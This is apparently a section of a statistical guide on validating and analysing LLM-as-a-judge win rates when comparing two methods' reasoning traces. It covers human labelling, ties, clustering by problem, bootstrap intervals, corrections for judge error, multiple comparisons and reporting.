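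A random sample may contain too few of the rarer verdicts, so it is better to draw up to 25 pairs from each of four groups: those where the new method won in both orders, those where the old method won in both orders, those where the verdict flipped, and those where the judge answered "no difference" both times. Within each group, the team should spread the sample over as many problems as possible and include both right and wrong answers. It then has to weight the results to match the full set. If the new method won 84 pairs consistently and the sample includes 25 of them, each one stands for about 3.4 pairs. Without these weights, agreement and kappa would reflect the sample's mix of verdicts instead of the full set's.

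Two people should label each behaviour, and each person should label only one behaviour, to avoid a halo effect. The annotators need the same definition, exclusions and rule for ties as the judge. They shouldn't see the judge's verdict, the correct answer or the names of the methods. They can practise on a dozen pairs from other problems and discuss those, but they must label the main set independently. Afterwards they can settle their disagreements, so that each pair has one final label to compare with the judge's.

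Most of the labelling time goes to reading. Two traces of 3,000 tokens each come to roughly 4,000 words, or 20 minutes of careful reading. A hundred pairs would take one person about 33 hours, and six people who each read every pair about 200 hours in total. A team without that much time could label fewer pairs, or validate only the behaviours it most wants to make claims about. Having people check the judge's quotations is quicker, but it won't reveal evidence that the judge overlooked.

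The team should choose its threshold for dropping a behaviour before it sees the results. Ramineni and colleagues used a kappa of 0.3, which seems low for comparing two similar methods. With no ties and both traces equally likely to win, a judge with a kappa of 0.3 is right 65% of the time. If the new method showed more of the behaviour in 60% of pairs, that judge would pick it in about 53%. A threshold of 0.4 is modestly better and about as strict as 100 pairs can support.

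| People with each other | Judge with people | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Any value | Rewrite the definition and label new pairs, or drop the behaviour |
| 0.4 or above | Below 0.4 | Change the prompt or the judge and test on new pairs, or drop the behaviour |
| 0.4 or above | 0.4 or above | Keep the behaviour and publish both figures |

Kappa doesn't show whether the judge's errors favour one method. Random errors pull the win rate towards 50%, but errors that favour one method can give it a lead even when the two are equal. The pairs that people called ties can help reveal this bias. If the judge named a winner in 30 of them and chose each method about 15 times, its mistakes roughly cancel. If it chose the new method 22 times and the old one 8 times, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time. In that case, the team shouldn't report the win rate for that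 behaviour uncorrected, even with a kappa above 0.4. It can use the same human labels to make the correction.

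## Analysing and reporting the win rates

A chart of win rates usually has a line at 50%, where the two methods are level. That line is in the right place only if the team has excluded the ties or split them between the methods.

### Where the neutral line is

In the earlier example with 240 pairs, the new method won 35%, the old method won 25%, and the other 40% counted as ties. With 40% ties, two equal methods would each win 30%, so 30% is the neutral line. On a chart with the line at 50%, the new method would appear to have lost heavily.

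| Calculation | New method | Neutral line | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wins, ties left in | 35.0% | 30% | – |
| Half a point for each tie | 55.0% | 50% | ±4.9 points |
| Ties excluded | 58.3% | 50% | ±8.1 points |

The last two rows give almost the same evidence that the methods differ, since each rate differs from 50% by just over its margin of error. Excluding ties makes the lead look bigger without making it more certain. The team should decide how to handle ties before it sees the verdicts.

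Forcing the judge to pick a winner doesn't avoid the problem. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices can't separate a real preference from hidden ties. For example, a judge could pick the new method in 60% of pairs because it really shows more of the behaviour in 60% and less in 40%. The judge would also pick it in 60% of pairs if it showed more in 20% and tied in the other 80%, with the judge splitting the ties evenly.

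### Pairs from the same problem

The margins in the table treat the 240 pairs as independent, but they come from only thirty problems. If one problem contains a trap that the new model nearly always checks for, it will win most of that problem's eight pairs, and the eighth win adds little evidence to the first seven.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to model evaluation:

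design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of pairs per problem and *r* is the correlation between the verdicts on two pairs from the same problem. As with the nine judges in the previous section, dividing by it gives the number of independent pairs. With eight pairs per problem and *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 3.1, so 240 pairs are worth about 77. The table shows the margin for a win rate near 50% with no ties.

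| *r* | Design effect | Independent pairs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 240 | ±6.3 points |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 141 | ±8.3 points |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 77 | ±11.1 points |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 46 | ±14.4 points |
| 1 | 8.0 | 30 | ±17.9 points |

The 0.3 is only an illustration, and a team should estimate the design effect from its own verdicts. It can average the eight scores for each problem and calculate the standard deviation of the thirty averages. If the verdicts were independent, this would be about 0.18. If the observed value is 0.31, the design effect is (0.31 / 0.18)², or about 3.

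*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a standard error for clustered results that makes the same allowance. When every problem has the same number of pairs, using it amounts to treating the thirty per-problem averages as the data.

Thirty is still a small number of clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against standard intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate. A simpler partial fix is to multiply the standard error by 2.05, the value for thirty clusters, instead of 1.96. This widens the margin from 11.1 points to 11.6.

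### Why crossing the rollouts adds so little

Comparing every combination of rollouts gives 1,920 pairs. The margin of error would be about 2 points if the pairs were independent, but they aren't. They come from the same thirty problems as before, and each trace now appears in eight pairs, so one unusually careful trace can win eight times.

Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between pairs that share no trace and 0.5 between pairs that share one. The 1,920 comparisons are then equivalent to about 85 independent ones, and the margin of error is 10.7 points, only slightly smaller than the 11.1 points from 240 one-to-one pairs. With thirty problems and *r* = 0.3, adding rollouts could never raise the equivalent number of independent comparisons above 100.

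Adding problems helps far more than adding pairs per problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, a team needs about 196 independent pairs. At *r* = 0.3, it could get the equivalent from 76 problems with eight pairs each (608 pairs) or from 128 problems with two pairs each (256 pairs).

### The bootstrap over problems

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty in trace comparisons by repeatedly resampling the data. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a version that resamples whole clusters instead of single results.

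1. Give each pair a score of 1, ½ or 0, averaged over the two orders.
2. Draw thirty problems at random from the thirty, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Take all the pairs from each problem drawn. If a problem appears twice, count its pairs twice.
4. Calculate the win rate for this sample in exactly the same way as the headline figure, including any adjustment for length or judge error.
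5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times and sort the results. The 250th and 9,750th values are the ends of the 95% interval.

This needs no estimate of *r*, and it works for crossed rollouts because all the pairs from a problem stay together. To compare two groups of pairs, the team calculates both win rates in each sample and takes the difference.

### An interval for the 600-pair study

Li and colleagues report a win rate of 55.9% for CPT, averaged over the two presentation orders. If their pairs were independent, the standard error would be

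½ √(0.452 × 0.548 / 115 + 0.667 × 0.333 / 132) = 0.031,

which gives an interval from 49.9% to 62.0%. The real interval is wider, because 129 of the 247 decided pairs come from the sixty AIME problems. With *r* = 0.3 it would run from roughly 49% to 63%. So the overall claim that CPT's traces are better is plausible, but this figure is also compatible with no difference.

The next table gives rough intervals for the subgroups, again treating the pairs as independent.

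| Pairs | Decided | Win rate for CPT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 144 | 49.9% | 42% to 58% |
| Both wrong | 103 | 64.6% | 55% to 74% |
| AIME 2024, both right | 28 | 67.7% | 53% to 82% |
| AIME 2024, both wrong | 34 | 53.1% | 36% to 70% |
| AIME 2025, both right | 31 | 48.7% | 32% to 65% |
| AIME 2025, both wrong | 36 | 83.0% | 71% to 95% |

The result for wrong answers is stronger than the headline result, since its interval excludes 50%. The claim that CPT helps *mainly* when both models fail is weaker, because it depends on the gap between 64.6% and 49.9%, which is 14.7 points with a margin of error of 12. The claim also doesn't hold in both AIME contests, since in 2024 CPT did better on the pairs with right answers.

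The 83.0% win rate is the highest of the twelve in the study's table, so some of it may be luck. But if the 36 pairs were independent, 30 wins would be very unlikely by chance, even allowing for twelve attempts. Clustering is the bigger worry. If the pairs came from ten problems and each problem's pairs all went the same way, the result would be like winning about eight out of ten, which happens by chance 11% of the time. A count of wins for each problem would show whether the wins were clustered this way.

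### Correcting for judge error

An interval around the judge's win rate covers only sampling error. It leaves out the judge's mistakes. Leaving ties aside, suppose the judge is right with probability *a* whichever method truly shows more of the behaviour. If the true win rate is *t*, the judge will report

*p* = *at* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *t*), so *t* = (*p* − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1).

With *p* = 0.60 and *a* = 0.80, the true rate is 0.40 / 0.60, or 67%. Correcting the rate makes the lead larger but no more certain, because the margin of error grows by the same factor as the distance from 50%.

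The correction gives a badly wrong win rate if the judge's errors favour one method. Both judges in this table are right 80% of the time and produce a win rate of 60%.

| | Errors balanced | Errors favour the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the new method shows more | 80% | 90% |
| Right when the old method shows more | 80% | 70% |
| Win rate the judge reports | 60% | 60% |
| Rate after the simple correction | 67% | 67% |
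| True rate | 67% | 50% |

In the second column the methods are equal, and the correction has enlarged a lead that doesn't exist. The remedy is to estimate the two accuracies separately and use

*t* = (*p* + *q*ₒ − 1) / (*q*ₙ + *q*ₒ − 1),

where *q*ₙ and *q*ₒ are the judge's accuracies when the new and the old method truly show more. For the second judge this gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%, as it should.

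Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted this formula from a 1978 method for imperfect medical tests. They also derived an interval that includes the uncertainty in the two accuracies, which a team has to estimate from a limited number of human labels. Apart from small-sample adjustments, their standard error is

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *q*ₒ(1 − *q*ₒ)/*m*ₒ + *t*² *q*ₙ(1 − *q*ₙ)/*m*ₙ ) / (*q*ₙ + *q*ₒ − 1),

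where *n* is the number of judged pairs and *m*ₙ and *m*ₒ are the numbers of labelled pairs that each method truly won. Take the balanced judge, 100 labelled pairs, and 240 judged pairs worth 77 independent ones. The estimate is 67% with a margin of 22 points, compared with 60% and 11 points before the correction.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on win rates from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous chatbot answers. The intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they tried on this data was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with balanced errors has to be right at least 85% of the time to do that, or have a kappa of about 0.71 if there are no ties. Most of the judges in the previous section fell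 short of that.

### A more precise correction

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared this formula with prediction-powered inference, which corrects the average directly:

corrected rate = human rate on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's rate on the other pairs − judge's rate on labelled pairs).

Suppose the new method's win rate on the labelled pairs is 57% according to people and 61% according to the judge, and the judge gives it 60% on the remaining pairs. With λ = 1, the corrected rate is 57 + 60 − 61 = 56%. The same calculation works when ties count as half points, and it allows for judge errors that favour one method. Chen and colleagues prove that this basic version is more precise than the accuracy formula in large samples. A refined version chooses λ to minimise the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight and the estimate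 relies mainly on the human labels.

Adding a judge's verdicts to human labels can reduce the margin of error only slightly. With 100 labelled pairs, 140 pairs that only the judge has compared, and a judge that is right 80% of the time, the margin falls from 9.8 points to 8.7, ignoring clustering. With thousands of judged pairs, it would fall to 7.8. A judge is therefore most useful when it covers many more problems than people could label.

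Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labelled pairs have a different true win rate from the rest. This matters if the labels come from an earlier project, but much less if the team follows the previous section's validation plan and applies the sampling weights, because the labelled pairs are then a sample of the same 240.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing old labels is risky with either method. In its experiment, judges marked two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge.

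| Estimate | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Accuracy formula, calibration shared between models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Prediction-powered, separate calibration for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made an already wrong estimate much worse, and its interval was still far from zero. Even the best method overstated Gemma's lead. On mathematics questions, where the models were practically tied, the shared correction again produced a clear difference, although the judge's accuracy on the two models did not differ significantly. Fiedler's judges marked single answers, but the same error can occur when a team calibrates a judge on one pair of training methods and applies the correction to another. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead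 of looking for a more favourable estimator.

### Several behaviours at once

Testing three behaviours gives three chances of a false positive. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. For *p*-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, the adjusted values are 0.036, 0.06 and 0.20, so only the first result remains below 0.05.

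Adjusting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. Brocai and Becker tested whether five measures of a judge's consistency predicted how well it reproduced human rankings. One correlation was −0.61, with an adjusted *p*-value of 0.17. That was the second smallest of the five *p*-values, so the unadjusted value must have been about 0.04, which would have looked significant if they had tested only that measure. The adjustment has to cover every comparison the team ran, including those it doesn't report. If the team names one main behaviour in advance, the result for that behaviour doesn't need adjusting.

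Holm's method guards against false alarms, but readers also need the correlations between the verdicts to judge how much separate evidence several agreeing results provide. The design effect again gives a rough estimate. If the verdicts on five questions have an average correlation of 0.8, they are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent questions. At that correlation, the five overlapping bars that Yang and colleagues report would provide little more evidence than one.

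### Three or more methods

With three methods, a judge's preferences can be non-transitive. The judge may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A. This could happen with traces if A has the most checks, B has the most thorough ones, and the judge weights a different feature in each comparison.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues looked for such patterns in comparisons of twenty chatbots (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ICML 2025). With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared were far apart and 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 21% to 23% regardless of the gap.

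These cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions and both orders, but a milder inconsistency remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, but won 72% of comparisons against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o's won only 68%. A leaderboard that compares every model with Claude 3 Opus would therefore rank GPT-4-Turbo higher, and one that uses Llama 3 70B would rank GPT-4o higher. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever model was the baseline.

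Newer judges seem less prone to outright cycles. Brocai and Becker found that none of their six judges produced a cycle in the sets of three texts they analysed. Nearly all the non-transitivity they found involved ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. That isn't really a contradiction, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every method with every other, then fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. The model gives each method a strength β and sets the probability that method *i* beats method *j* at 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))). This approach raised the rank correlation with human preferences on Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 85.4%. With a length adjustment, the correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

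With three training methods, there are only three pairs to compare, so the team can check the model's fit by hand. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. If A actually beats C only 50% of the time, a single ranking would mislead readers, and the team should report the three win rates instead.

### What to publish

1. The full prompt, the judge's version and settings, the rule for ties, and which of these the team fixed before the run.
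2. The numbers of problems, rollouts and pairs, and how the team formed the pairs.
3. For each behaviour, the counts of consistent wins, flips, agreed ties, mixed verdicts and failed calls.
4. The win rate with ties split, its interval from a bootstrap over problems, and the design effect.
5. The same win rate for each correctness group, and after adjusting for length.
6. The number of human labels, the judge's accuracy when each method truly showed more of the behaviour, and the corrected win rate.
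7. The number of behaviours tested, the adjusted *p*-values, and the correlations between behaviours.
8. For three or more methods, the win rate for every pair of methods.
9. A file with one row per verdict, including the problem's identifier, so that readers can repeat the analysis.

This is how the main results might read, with invented figures.

We compared 240 pairs of traces from 30 problems, showing each pair to the judge in both orders and counting ties and flipped verdicts as half a win. The new method's traces showed more self-reflection, with a win rate of 66% (95% interval 57% to 75%, bootstrap over problems; adjusted p = 0.001), or 63% (53% to 73%) after correcting for judge error with 100 human-labelled pairs. Their win rate for premature commitment, where a win means showing more of it, was 41% (32% to 50%), which is inconclusive after adjusting for three behaviours (p = 0.08).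 We found no clear difference in backtracking (55%, 46% to 64%), where the judge named a consistent winner in only 144 pairs. Verdicts on self-reflection and backtracking had a correlation of 0.6, so they should not be read as independent findings. We conclude only that the new method's traces contain more visible checking on these problems.
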